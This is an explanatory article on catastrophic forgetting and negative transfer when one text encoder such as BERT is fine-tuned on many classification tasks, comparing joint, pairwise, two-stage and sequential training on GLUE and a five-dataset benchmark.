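# Catastrophic forgetting and negative transfer when one language model is fine-tuned on many classification tasks

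## One encoder, many classification tasks: how performance is lost and measured

Catastrophic forgetting and negative transfer are two ways a neural network can lose accuracy when it has to perform more than one task. In catastrophic forgetting, the network learns one task, trains on another, and then does badly on the earlier one. In negative transfer, which can happen even when the network trains on several tasks at once, it ends up worse at one of them than a network trained on that task alone. Engineers run into both problems when they want a single language model to classify many kinds of text, such as film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic.

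The models studied are mostly small encoders, which are pre-trained networks that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers). Most of this literature starts from BERT, an encoder that Google researchers published in 2018. How training on one task lowers performance on another depends on which parts of the model the tasks share.

### From a text to a label

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe the path from input to output. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front of them. A pair of texts goes in as one sequence with a separator between the two. Twelve layers then process the sequence, and each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of the whole sequence. The last layer's output at the position of the classification token, a vector h of 768 numbers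 in the base version of BERT, stands for the text as a whole. This is the pooled vector. (Some other encoders average the vectors of all the tokens instead.)

On top sits the classification head, a small layer that turns h into label scores. For K labels it is a matrix W with K rows and 768 columns, and the product z = Wh holds one score per label. The softmax function makes probabilities of the scores:

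p(c | h) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The cross-entropy loss on a training example is −log p(correct label). If two labels have scores 2 and 0, the higher-scoring label gets a probability of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if that label is correct and 2.13 if it is not. Training computes the gradient of this loss, which shows whether increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

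Full fine-tuning takes those steps on every weight of the encoder as well as on the head. A two-label head has 1,536 weights and BERT-base has 110 million, so nearly all the weights that change are in the encoder, which several tasks would have to share. Leaving the encoder unchanged lowers accuracy. Before fine-tuning, BERT has been trained only to predict masked words and judge whether one sentence follows another, and Devlin and colleagues warn that the pooled vector is not yet a meaningful summary of a sentence. In *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) fed BERT's vectors as fixed features into another network and misclassified 6.79% of IMDb film reviews; full fine-tuning reduced the error to 5.40%.

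### Why share, and who still uses small encoders

Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for every task. For eight tasks, this requires 880 million weights, or about 3.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. One shared encoder with eight two-label heads requires 110 million weights plus about 12,000 for the heads. A server then needs to keep only one model in memory, and if the same text needs several labels, one pass through the encoder can produce the input for all the heads.

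The constraint is tighter on phones. *Multi-Task Pre-Finetuning of Lightweight Transformer Encoders for Text Classification and NER*, a 2025 paper from Samsung, describes a mobile operating system that holds a single encoder, which each app calls with its own small add-on. The encoders are tiny, with 33 million weights in MiniLM and 67 million in DistilBERT. When Samsung's researchers prepared MiniLM jointly for text classification and for finding names in text, the plain joint version averaged 70.0 across their test datasets, against 70.5 for two separately prepared encoders, which is a small example of the loss at issue here.

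Text encoders still appear to be widely used despite the rise of large chat models. According to an article on the model repository Hugging Face (2025), text encoders made up more than 45% of downloads among its 50 most downloaded publishers, while decoders, the type of model behind chatbots, made up 9.5%. These figures describe only open models, since downloads don't include use through paid interfaces.

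*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares fine-tuned encoders with prompts to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AG News, a dataset of news topics, the best encoder reached an F1 score of 94.6 and the best chat model 91.4. The chat models did better on IMDb, 96.5 to 94.8, and results on the other two datasets were close. A million AG News requests cost $6 to $10 with an encoder and $276 to $1,272 with a chat model. Newer chat models may have closed the accuracy gap, but at more than twenty times the cost, they could get much cheaper and still cost more than an encoder. The encoders' speed advantage was less consistent, since GPT-4o had a shorter median response time than BERT on the long IMDb reviews. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (2025) studies a different task, checking whether a passage supports an answer to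 a query, and reports that fine-tuning the encoder ModernBERT costs less than 5,000 queries to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

### Three losses that share two names

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the "ones" addition facts (1 + 1, 1 + 2 and so on) until it got them all right, and then trained it on the twos. After a single round of twos it could no longer do the ones. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) credits their paper and one by Roger Ratcliff with bringing the problem to the field's attention. McCloskey and Cohen also found that a network could learn two lists of associations if trained on both concurrently, but that training on one list after the other ruined its performance on the first.

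Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, proposed training on related tasks in parallel with a shared representation, so that what the network learns for one task helps with the others. In an earlier paper, Caruana had attributed this benefit to error gradients from different tasks adding up at the shared layer. Related tasks then act like extra training examples, so tasks with small datasets might benefit most. By contrast, *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines negative transfer as the case where data or knowledge from a source reduces performance on the target.

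Forgetting, in the strict sense, is a drop in performance on an earlier task caused by later training without that task's data. Joint training keeps all the data present to the end, so a jointly trained model that scores below the single-task baseline (the score of a separate copy trained on that dataset only) has not forgotten the task. It may never have reached the baseline. This matters in practice because the standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into later training, and joint training already does that with every example it has. However, if a training script runs through a small dataset early and trains only on the large ones for the last few hours, the run is sequential for the small dataset.

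Loss of pre-trained knowledge is a separate problem that is often also called forgetting. Sun and colleagues use "catastrophic forgetting" for the erasure of what BERT learned in pre-training. Their evidence is a set of learning curves on IMDb, where fine-tuning went well with a learning rate of 0.00002 but failed to converge with 0.0004. The curves are useful for choosing a learning rate, but they are weak evidence of erased knowledge, because steps that are too large can make training fail even when there is nothing to erase, and nobody tested what BERT still knew afterwards. This loss can also occur when there is only one task, so the single-task baseline may already include it, and a comparison with that baseline cannot reveal it.

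Classification datasets can differ in domain or in task. IMDb and Yelp reviews are two domains of one task, because the labels are positive and negative in both and only the subject matter changes, from films to restaurants and other businesses. One head can serve both, and they conflict only where the same wording calls for different labels, as "unpredictable" might for a plot and for a waiter. Judging sentiment and judging grammar are different tasks. The sentence "This film bored me" is negative but grammatical, so the model needs a separate head or some other signal of which judgment to make. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, point out that identical inputs can have different targets in different tasks, and they supply a task descriptor with each example to resolve the ambiguity. Studies of both kinds are called multi-task learning, but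 results from several domains of one task are probably weak evidence about conflicts between tasks.

### A model with one weight

The difference between forgetting and negative transfer shows up in a model with a single shared weight t and two tasks with these losses:

L1 = (t − 1)² / 2

L2 = (t + 1)² / 2

Task 1's loss is lowest at t = 1 and task 2's at t = −1. Separate models reach a loss of 0 on each task. Joint training minimises the sum, L1 + L2 = t² + 1, and settles at t = 0, where the gradients of −1 and +1 cancel and each task has a loss of 0.5. Training on task 1 and then on task 2 moves t to 1 and then all the way to −1, because the loss in the second phase doesn't include task 1.

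| Training | Final t | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Task 1, then task 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

If joint training starts at t = 0, the two gradients cancel from the outset and the weight never changes. The model performs worse than the baseline on both tasks, which is negative transfer, but it has forgotten nothing because it never learned anything. The gradients are summed as in Caruana, but here they have opposite signs.

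We can give each task a private weight, b1 or b2, that adds to t, as a crude stand-in for a head. Joint training from zero leaves t at 0, moves b1 to 1 and b2 to −1, and brings both losses to 0. In sequential training, task 1 moves t and b1 to 0.5 each. Task 2 then needs t + b2 = −1, and since gradient descent splits the change evenly, t ends at −0.25 and b2 at −0.75. Task 1 now has t + b1 = 0.25 and a loss of 0.28. This is far better than 2, but some loss remains because the shared weight moved while b1 stayed where it was. Full fine-tuning with one head per task has the same weakness.

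The tasks in the toy example conflict by design. An encoder with 110 million weights may well have settings that suit both tasks, and whether real tasks produce gradient conflict (gradients that oppose each other or differ greatly in size) has to be tested. The toy example also leaves out positive transfer, because it has no unseen data on which a related task could help.

### Scores for forgetting and transfer

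Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after the model has finished training on task i, with T tasks in all. Final average accuracy is the plain mean at the end:

A = (1/T) Σ_j a(T, j)

For forgetting, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, take the best accuracy that the model ever had on a task before the last round of training and subtract the final one. Average forgetting is the mean over all tasks but the last:

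F = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{j<T} [ max_{i<T} a(i, j) − a(T, j) ]

In Chaudhry and colleagues' example, accuracy on task 1 goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5 as three more tasks are learned. They measure forgetting as the drop from the highest earlier accuracy to the final accuracy, which is 0.3. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead compare the final accuracy with the accuracy just after the task was learned, which gives a drop of 0.2. They call the signed change backward transfer, which is negative when accuracy falls. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the maximum because it includes gains made while learning later tasks. They do not discuss that the maximum of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so with small test sets their measure will show some forgetting where there is none.

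Transfer relative to the single-task baseline is simpler. If m(j) is the shared model's final accuracy on task j and s(j) the baseline, then

transfer on task j = m(j) − s(j)

and a negative value is negative transfer, provided that the model trained jointly. In sequential training the same gap mixes two things, and it pays to split it:

a(T, j) − s(j) = [a(T, j) − a(j, j)] + [a(j, j) − s(j)]

The first term on the right is the change since the model learned the task, and the second is the shortfall or gain at the moment of learning. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) averages the second term over tasks and calls it forward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the same name for a different measure, accuracy on a task before any training on it, compared with that of a randomly initialised network. Chaudhry and colleagues use a different reference,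 a model trained on all the data so far, and call the shortfall intransigence.

Average forgetting can be very misleading on its own, since a model that learned little has little to forget. A two-label classifier that falls from 52% to 50% accuracy forgets less than one that falls from 94% to 84%, but only the second is still useful. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on twenty versions of a handwritten-digit task, each rotated by a different angle. Twenty separate small networks, each with a twentieth of the hidden units, forgot nothing, but their average accuracy after one pass through the data was only 0.56. Their own method, which stores old examples and blocks updates that would raise the loss on them, reached 0.86.

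The ordinary network that trained on the twenty tasks in turn ended with an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass per task. With five passes, it ended at 0.43 and −0.40. Adding back the accuracy it lost gives an average accuracy just after learning each task of about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The shorter run forgot little in good part because it had learned the tasks poorly. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) sensibly reports this just-learned accuracy as a separate measure.

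The baseline needs as much care as the metric. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) shows that negative transfer can only be usefully defined relative to a training algorithm, so the shared model and the baseline should differ only in the extra data. This is difficult with BERT because Devlin and colleagues chose the best of four learning rates for each task, while a shared encoder normally uses one learning rate for all tasks. Some of what looks like interference between tasks may therefore come from using a single learning rate.

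### The GLUE datasets

Most of the comparisons use GLUE, a benchmark of nine English datasets that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing material. Eight are classification tasks, and the ninth, STS-B, is a regression task with similarity scores from 1 to 5. The last column gives the test scores of BERT-base when Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned it on each dataset alone.

| Dataset | Training examples | Task | BERT-base alone |
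|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 84.6 (accuracy, familiar genres) |
| QQP | 364,000 | Do two questions mean the same? | 71.2 (F1) |
| QNLI | 105,000 | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 90.5 (accuracy) |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | Is a sentence from a film review positive? | 93.5 (accuracy) |
| CoLA | 8,500 | Is a sentence grammatical? | 52.1 (Matthews correlation) |
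| STS-B | 7,000 | How similar are two sentences? | 85.8 (Spearman correlation) |
| MRPC | 3,700 | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 88.9 (F1) |
| RTE | 2,500 | Does one sentence entail another? | 66.4 (accuracy) |
| WNLI | 634 | Does a sentence still follow with its pronoun replaced? | left out |

The sizes come from Wang and colleagues; Devlin and colleagues give slightly different ones for QNLI, STS-B and MRPC. Wang and colleagues included the small datasets to favour models that share knowledge across tasks. They expected that separate models for each task would therefore be uncompetitive without outside knowledge. BERT then did very well with separate models because pre-training supplied that knowledge.

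The sizes of the training and test sets in the table affect all results measured on these tasks. MNLI has more than 150 times as many training examples as RTE, so joint training that samples in proportion to size includes very little RTE data. RTE's test set has about 3,000 examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points at 66% accuracy. WNLI's has 146, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. A one-point drop on RTE between two single runs could easily be chance, whereas the same drop on MNLI, with 20,000 test examples, would be about three times the standard error of the difference.

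## Accuracy comparisons: joint training against separate and pairwise training

The simplest evidence on negative transfer comes from comparing the scores of models trained in different ways on the same datasets. *When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate Fine-Tuning* (Weller, Seppi and Gardner, 2022) reports a large comparison of this kind for GLUE. It tests how other datasets can best raise the score on a target dataset. In two-stage training, the encoder trains on one supporting dataset and then on the target alone. In pairwise joint training, it trains on both mixed together. In all-task training, a single model trains on a mix of all nine GLUE datasets.

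The encoder was DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, which is BERT with longer and better pre-training. Each setting used five random seeds, which varied the head's starting weights and the order of the examples. Each of the nine target tasks was paired with eight partner tasks, so the five seeds produced 360 pairwise joint models and five all-task models.

| Dataset | All nine at once | Two-stage, average partner | Pairwise joint, average partner | Best partner and method |
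|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 74.2 | 84.0 | 80.8 | 84.3 |
| QQP | 80.2 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 89.5 |
| QNLI | 84.9 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| SST-2 | 90.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 92.9 |
| CoLA | 35.8 | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.5 |
| STS-B | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 88.8 |
| MRPC | 85.4 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 90.2 |
| RTE | 67.4 | 61.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| WNLI | 54.4 | 45.0 | 56.1 | 57.7 |
| Mean | 73.3 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 80.7 |

All-task training came last of the three methods on seven of the nine datasets. The last column is an upper limit because it uses the best partner, chosen after the results were known. The 1.5-point gap between two-stage and pairwise joint training comes mostly from WNLI, the smallest dataset, which accounts for about 1.2 points. Without WNLI, the two methods average 79.7 and 79.9, and all-task training is still about four points behind, at 75.7.

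The table has no row for a model trained on the target dataset alone, so it cannot show negative transfer. The first stage of two-stage training produced five such models for every dataset, but the tables omit their scores. For MNLI, the two-stage score is probably close to what a model trained on MNLI alone would get. Up to ten passes over such a large dataset should erase most of what the encoder learned before, and MNLI reached only 84.3 even with its best partner. If so, all-task training lowered MNLI accuracy by about ten points.

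The two better methods also don't produce a shared model. Weller and colleagues scored each model only on its target dataset, so these methods need nine encoders for nine datasets, and only the all-task model saves memory.

### The size rule

Pairwise joint training tends to work better than two-stage training when the target dataset has fewer training examples than its partner, and worse when it has more. Weller and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the methods in 53 of 72 pairs of target and partner, and 49 of those 53 fit this pattern. They used a lenient significance threshold of 10%, at which about seven of the 72 pairs would pass by chance if the methods never differed. But chance differences would go against the pattern as often as they fit it, so chance cannot explain 49 out of 53.

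Choosing the method by size gave an average of 78.3. This gain does not depend on WNLI. When WNLI is excluded, choosing by size averages 81.1, more than a point above using either method for every task.

Dataset size might only have been a proxy for some other difference between the datasets, so Weller and colleagues varied it directly. With QNLI as the target, they cut MNLI to sizes ranging from a third of QNLI's to three times QNLI's. Joint training improved relative to two-stage training as MNLI grew, and the two methods performed equally well when the datasets were the same size. The same happened when they removed half of QNLI. Repeating the 72-pair comparison with BERT instead of DistilRoBERTa also gave a similar pattern.

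Three of the four exceptions have MRPC as the target, for no obvious reason. The fourth is RTE with MNLI as its partner, where two-stage training won although MNLI is far larger. This exception matters because the two datasets cover nearly the same task and are an obvious pair to combine. Phang and colleagues (2018), whose results Weller and colleagues reprint, tested this pair with OpenAI's first GPT model and did include a single-task baseline. RTE accuracy was 54.2 with training on RTE alone, 70.4 with training on MNLI first, and 68.6 with joint training on both. Each figure comes from one run, so the gap between 70.4 and 68.6 means little, but both are far above 54.2.

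Nobody has established why the rule works. Weller and colleagues suggest that a small supporting dataset gives a large target dataset a good starting point, while a large supporting dataset moves the weights too far for a small target dataset to use them. They doubt that forgetting explains the rule, because forgetting in the second stage would mainly lower the score on the supporting dataset, and the comparison doesn't include that score.

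### Joint models against single-task baselines

Other studies do have a baseline, but some of them fine-tune the joint model again on each target task before scoring it. This step, called re-tuning below, gives every task its own copy of the encoder. The result then shows whether joint training is a good starting point for separate models, but it is little evidence of how well one encoder can serve all the tasks.

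Sun and colleagues trained BERT-base jointly on IMDb, Yelp, AG News and DBPedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 topics), with one head per dataset. They then trained every jointly trained model further on each dataset at a lower learning rate. Compared with separate training, the error rate fell from 5.40% to 5.36% on IMDb, from 2.28% to 2.19% on Yelp, from 5.25% to 5.20% on AG News and from 0.71% to 0.68% on DBPedia. The difference is four headlines out of 7,600 on AG News and ten reviews out of 25,000 on IMDb. When they started from a BERT with extra pre-training on classification texts, the joint step lowered the error rate on IMDb from 5.18% to 4.96% but raised it slightly on Yelp and AG News. Joint training seems to have made almost no difference to the final models, and the paper gives no scores from before the re-tuning.

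In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) started from BERT-Large and trained one model, MT-DNN, jointly on all nine GLUE datasets. On the GLUE test sets, BERT-Large with separate fine-tuning averaged 80.5, the joint model 81.7, and the joint model after re-tuning 82.7.

Clark and colleagues (2019), in *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, made the cleanest comparison of the three. They also used BERT-Large and GLUE, but left out WNLI and reported the median of at least 20 seeds on the development sets. Single-task models averaged 84.0, and the joint model averaged 85.5 before any re-tuning on individual tasks. Re-tuning added 0.3 points, but they argue that it partly defeats the purpose of multi-task learning because it produces one model per task.

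The table gives the change from the single-task baseline in points.

| Dataset | MT-DNN, joint only | MT-DNN, re-tuned | BAM's joint model, no re-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| QQP | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| QNLI | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| SST-2 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| CoLA | −1.6 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| STS-B | +2.3 | +2.3 | −0.2 |
| MRPC | +0.8 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| RTE | +9.0 | +11.3 | +11.7 |

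RTE accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 points that MT-DNN gains on average before re-tuning, and for nearly all of the 1.5-point average gain in BAM. On the other seven datasets, the joint BERT-Large in BAM is within 0.3 points of the baseline. Overall, joint training in these two studies did no harm on most datasets and helped greatly on one.

Liu and colleagues write that their joint model, MT-DNN, beats BERT on every task except CoLA, but their table also shows small drops on SST-2 and MNLI. These drops are too small to matter. The 0.3-point drop on SST-2 is about five of the 1,800 test sentences. Some of MT-DNN's gains come not from joint training but from its more elaborate heads for sentence pairs and its treatment of QNLI as a ranking problem. A single-task version with the same heads scored 72.0 on the RTE development set, against 71.1 for BERT-Large and 83.4 for the re-tuned MT-DNN, so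 the heads explain little of the gain on RTE.

RTE benefits from joint training because it is small and closely related to MNLI, a much larger dataset. Clark and colleagues tested this with models that also learned from the predictions of single-task models. Accuracy on RTE was 70.0 when it was trained alone, 83.4 with MNLI, and 82.8 with all the other datasets. It was 75.1 with QQP, CoLA and SST-2, which have little to do with entailment. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't require a related task, perhaps because extra data of any kind keeps a large encoder from overfitting such a small dataset.

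CoLA is small too, but it is the only GLUE dataset that tests grammar. Its score fell by 1.6 points in MT-DNN, and it has by far the lowest score in the all-task DistilRoBERTa. Liu and colleagues think that joint training underfits CoLA, and re-tuning did raise its score from 58.9 to 62.5. The large datasets have little to gain from the others because they already have plenty of examples, and their scores fell sharply in the DistilRoBERTa experiment.

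### Why MNLI lost ten points in one study and almost none in another

Clark and colleagues got 86.5 on MNLI from joint training and 86.6 from separate training. In the table from Weller and colleagues, the all-task model is 9.8 points below the two-stage average on MNLI. The two studies mixed nearly the same datasets, so combining GLUE tasks does not have to cause a ten-point loss.

Tuning is a plausible reason for the difference. Weller and colleagues took a learning rate of 0.00002 and other default settings from a software library's GLUE example and used them throughout. Clark and colleagues adapted their settings to joint training, with a learning rate of 0.0001, twice as many passes over the data as for single tasks, and batches four times as large. Encoder size may also matter, since BERT-Large is several times the size of DistilRoBERTa and a larger encoder may have more capacity to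 learn conflicting tasks.

The all-task model may also have seen too little MNLI data. MNLI makes up about 41% of the GLUE training examples, and the model scored 74.2 on it when datasets were sampled in proportion to size. When Weller and colleagues sampled all nine datasets equally, MNLI's share fell to 11% and its score to 50.7. Undertraining could explain the drop, but so could gradient conflict, because a smaller share for MNLI means more updates from the other tasks. An accuracy table cannot distinguish these explanations. A much longer run might, because more training steps should reduce undertraining but not a real conflict.

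MT-DNN's recovery on CoLA is ambiguous for a similar reason. Re-tuning changes both the encoder and the head, so we cannot tell from the resulting score whether the joint encoder still held the information about grammar or had to relearn it.

Scores on the small datasets also vary between random seeds. Clark and colleagues found standard deviations of more than one point on CoLA, RTE and MRPC for joint models, and larger ones for single-task models. With five seeds and a standard deviation of one point, two methods have to differ by roughly 1.3 points before the difference is convincing. Some single-task runs failed, scoring below 70 on MRPC, while joint training was more reliable. A study with one run per method could therefore show a large gain from joint training only because the single-task run failed.

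Published baselines can also mislead in the other direction, making joint training look worse than it is. ModernBERT is an encoder from late 2024 that improves on BERT's design. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports GLUE scores obtained by searching for training settings separately on each dataset. The models for RTE, MRPC and STS-B started from one already fine-tuned on MNLI, so their scores reflect two stages of fine-tuning, although they look like single-task baselines in a results table. A shared ModernBERT that scores below the published RTE result may do no worse than a model fine-tuned on RTE alone.

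### From nine datasets to a hundred

Two large projects in 2021 tested whether joint training had fallen short simply because it used too few tasks. In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa jointly on 46 datasets with 4.8 million examples in total, then re-tuned it on each target task. Twenty-six of the datasets were for classification, and the rest covered summarisation, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning.

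To balance the tasks, they divided each loss by log n, where n is the task's number of labels. A model that guesses evenly among n labels has a cross-entropy loss of log n, which is 0.69 for two labels and 2.64 for fourteen, so tasks with more labels start with larger losses. The division puts all tasks on the same scale. Each update also averaged gradients from 64 batches, each drawn from a randomly chosen task. In a test with 35 datasets, this averaging worked better than updating on one dataset at a time.

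For RoBERTa-base re-tuned on each task, the joint stage raised the RTE score from 78.7 to 87.8, MRPC from 90.2 to 91.7 and SST-2 from 94.8 to 96.7. MNLI rose by only half a point, and QQP did not improve. As in the GLUE studies, the gains were largest on tasks with little training data.

To test the effect of the number of datasets, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained seven versions of RoBERTa-base, from 10 datasets up to the full collection, each adding datasets to the previous version's set. With fewer than about 15 datasets, most targets did worse after the joint stage than with plain RoBERTa. The effect became positive somewhere between 10 and 25 datasets, depending on the target, and kept growing as more were added. RTE was again the exception and improved from the start. Aghajanyan and colleagues conclude that earlier failures of joint training came from a lack of scale.

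The claim of a turning point in the number of datasets is somewhat too strong. Each larger collection also contained more examples, and the datasets were added in only one order, so a few useful late additions could have produced the same curve. MT-DNN also improved after re-tuning with only nine datasets, well below the supposed turning point.

In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured transfer between kinds of task. They used T5, which writes its answer as text and so needs no classification heads, and formed eight families of three datasets each. The classification family contained IMDb, GoEmotions (emotion labels) and Civil Comments (toxic comments). They trained one model on each pair of families for 200,000 steps, split evenly between the two, and compared it with models trained on a single family.

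The result depends heavily on the baseline. Joint training did worse in 21 of 56 cases than training on a single family for 100,000 steps, which uses the same amount of that family's data. It did worse in 38 cases than training on a single family for the full 200,000 steps. In the 17 cases that make up the difference, adding the other family's data helped, but less than training longer on the family's own data. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone who already has a fixed dataset and enough computing time.

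Classification scores changed little when classification was trained jointly with other tasks. The classification family scored 77.1 after 100,000 steps alone, 77.5 after 200,000 steps alone, and between 76.8 and 77.7 when paired with other tasks. Closed-book question answering, where the model has to recall facts without a text to consult, fell from 20.0 alone to 7.8 when trained with summarisation. Large losses in multi-task studies may therefore come from tasks quite unlike classification, and an average over mixed tasks probably overstates the risk for someone who only wants to classify texts.

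Aribandi and colleagues then added labelled tasks to pre-training and fine-tuned the resulting models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The average score was 76.1 without extra tasks, 76.4 with 48 tasks from the families that had transferred best, 77.0 with 55 random tasks and 79.9 with all 107. Picking tasks by how well they had trained together was no better than picking them at random. Like the *Muppet* result, this is evidence about preparing an encoder for later fine-tuning. Neither result shows that one model can perform 46 or 107 tasks as well as separate models can.

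### Newer encoders

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are smaller and mostly show small effects. Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, fine-tuned ModernBERT and SBERT, a sentence encoder, on over a million sentences from party manifestos. One task was to label each sentence as left, right or neither on economic policy, and the other was to label it as liberal, traditional or neither on social values. They turned the labels into a score for each manifesto and measured how closely the resulting ranking matched that of human coders. They expected joint training to help because the two scales are correlated.

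Joint training made almost no difference. Over five seeds, ModernBERT's rank correlations were 0.87 and 0.83 with separate models and 0.86 and 0.83 with a shared encoder and two heads. SBERT's went from 0.88 and 0.83 to 0.87 and 0.84. Joint training may have brought no gain because both tasks use the same sentences, so it added labels but no new text. These correlations could also hide a modest loss in sentence-level accuracy. The separate models mislabelled over 30% of the sentences that expressed a position, but much of that error averaged out over a whole manifesto.

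*Multi-Task Pre-Finetuning of Lightweight Transformer Encoders for Text Classification and NER*, a Samsung study of small encoders, reports a loss when the tasks differ more. Pre-finetuning MiniLM only on named entity recognition (NER) lowered its later average on 16 classification datasets from 55.1 to 53.9, and pre-finetuning it only on classification lowered its NER score from 76.4 to 74.6. With joint pre-finetuning, classification came within 0.3 points of the separately pre-finetuned encoder (63.6 against 63.9), while NER was 0.7 points behind and no better than with no pre-finetuning. The classification scores come from a new linear classifier trained on each dataset, so they measure how useful the encoder's vectors are, not how well a single finished model handles all the tasks.

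Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, also used BERT-base and eight GLUE tasks but froze the encoder and trained only LoRA modules. Each module is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix, and its rank, the inner dimension of the product, sets its size. Over ten runs at a total rank of 32, one module shared by all eight tasks averaged 0.712 and eight private modules averaged 0.727, so sharing lost about one and a half points at equal total size. The shared module scored 0.712 at rank 2 and 0.715 at rank 64, so making it bigger hardly helped. The loss from sharing may not carry over to full fine-tuning, where the whole encoder can adapt.

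Results from large generative models are mixed. *ProBel* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on five propaganda-detection tasks. Joint training matched or beat separate models in most settings, with the largest gains on English classification and small losses on marking the exact passages. *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports severe interference when a generative model was trained jointly on mental-health, emotion and sentiment labels. Training on the tasks in sequence avoided this interference and produced no invalid labels. Only a model that writes out its answer can produce invalid labels, because a classification head always picks from a fixed list.

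## Sequential training: how much accuracy on earlier datasets is lost

When an encoder trains on datasets one after another instead of jointly, it can lose nearly all its accuracy on the early ones. The size of the drop depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and including a small amount of old data in later training removes most of it.

### The five-dataset benchmark

The standard experiment comes from *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues, 2019). It uses AG News (4 news topics), Yelp and Amazon (reviews rated from one to five stars), DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) and Yahoo (questions and answers on 10 topics). Each dataset has 115,000 training examples and 7,600 test examples, so differences in size don't affect the results. Yelp and Amazon share their five labels, which leaves 33 classes in a single output layer. BERT-base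 is trained once on all 575,000 examples, one dataset at a time, in one of four random orders. It isn't told which dataset a text belongs to, in training or at test time.

Plain sequential training averaged 18.4% accuracy over the four dataset orders, compared with 73.6% for joint training. In the order Yelp, AG News, DBPedia, Amazon, Yahoo, the final model scored 68.7% on Yahoo, 4.3% on Amazon, 1.1% on Yelp, and zero on AG News and DBPedia. Random guessing among the 33 labels would score about 3%, so the model was probably giving almost every text a label from the last dataset.

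Wang, Mehta and colleagues (2020) reran the benchmark in *Efficient Meta Lifelong-Learning with Limited Memory* and added their own method, Meta-MbPA. The table compares average accuracies from the two studies.

| Training | Original, 2019 | Rerun, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 18.4 | 37.8 |
| Sequential with replay | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| Replay plus adaptation to each test text (MbPA++) | 70.6 | 75.3 |
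| Meta-MbPA | – | 77.3 |
| Joint | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Separate model for each dataset | 60.7 | 78.3 |

The plain sequential score doubled in the rerun, although both studies used BERT-base with the same learning rate and batch size. In the order given above, the rerun ended with 95.8 on DBPedia, compared with zero in the original. Neither paper explains the difference, but something seems to have gone wrong with DBPedia in the original. A BERT trained on that dataset alone scored only 30.5 there and 99.2 in the rerun, so the 2020 figures are safer to use. The 30.5 also undermines the claim by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues that MbPA++ beats separate models through positive transfer. If it were replaced with 99.2, their separate models would average 74.5, above the 70.6 for MbPA++.

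In the rerun, plain sequential training scored about 82 on whichever dataset came last, and separate models average 82.4 on the same datasets. The network therefore learned each new dataset about as well as a separate model did, and nearly all of the 40-point gap in the table comes from forgetting datasets it had already learned.

Accuracy on an earlier dataset doesn't fall steadily as training continues. When AG News came first, accuracy on it was 94.2 after training, 45.9 after Yelp, 30.2 after Amazon and 0.0 after Yahoo. The largest drop came after Yelp, whose star ratings have nothing in common with news topics, so new labels can greatly reduce accuracy on an earlier dataset without resembling the old ones. When Yelp came first, accuracy on it fell from 62.5 to 4.3 after Yahoo, then rose to 60.4 after Amazon, without any more Yelp data. Training on Amazon, which has the same labels and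 task, may have taught the model the task again, or may only have made it use star ratings as answers again.

Task order matters for the same reason. Average accuracy in the rerun ranged from 28.6 to 44.8 depending on the order. The best order ended with Amazon and then Yelp, so the last phase of training helped with both datasets. Results from a single order could easily be off by ten points.

### Known and unknown tasks

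In class-incremental evaluation, the model chooses among the classes from every task so far. In task-incremental evaluation, the tester tells the model which task each example comes from, and the model chooses only among that task's classes. The five-dataset benchmark is class-incremental, except that Yelp and Amazon share labels.

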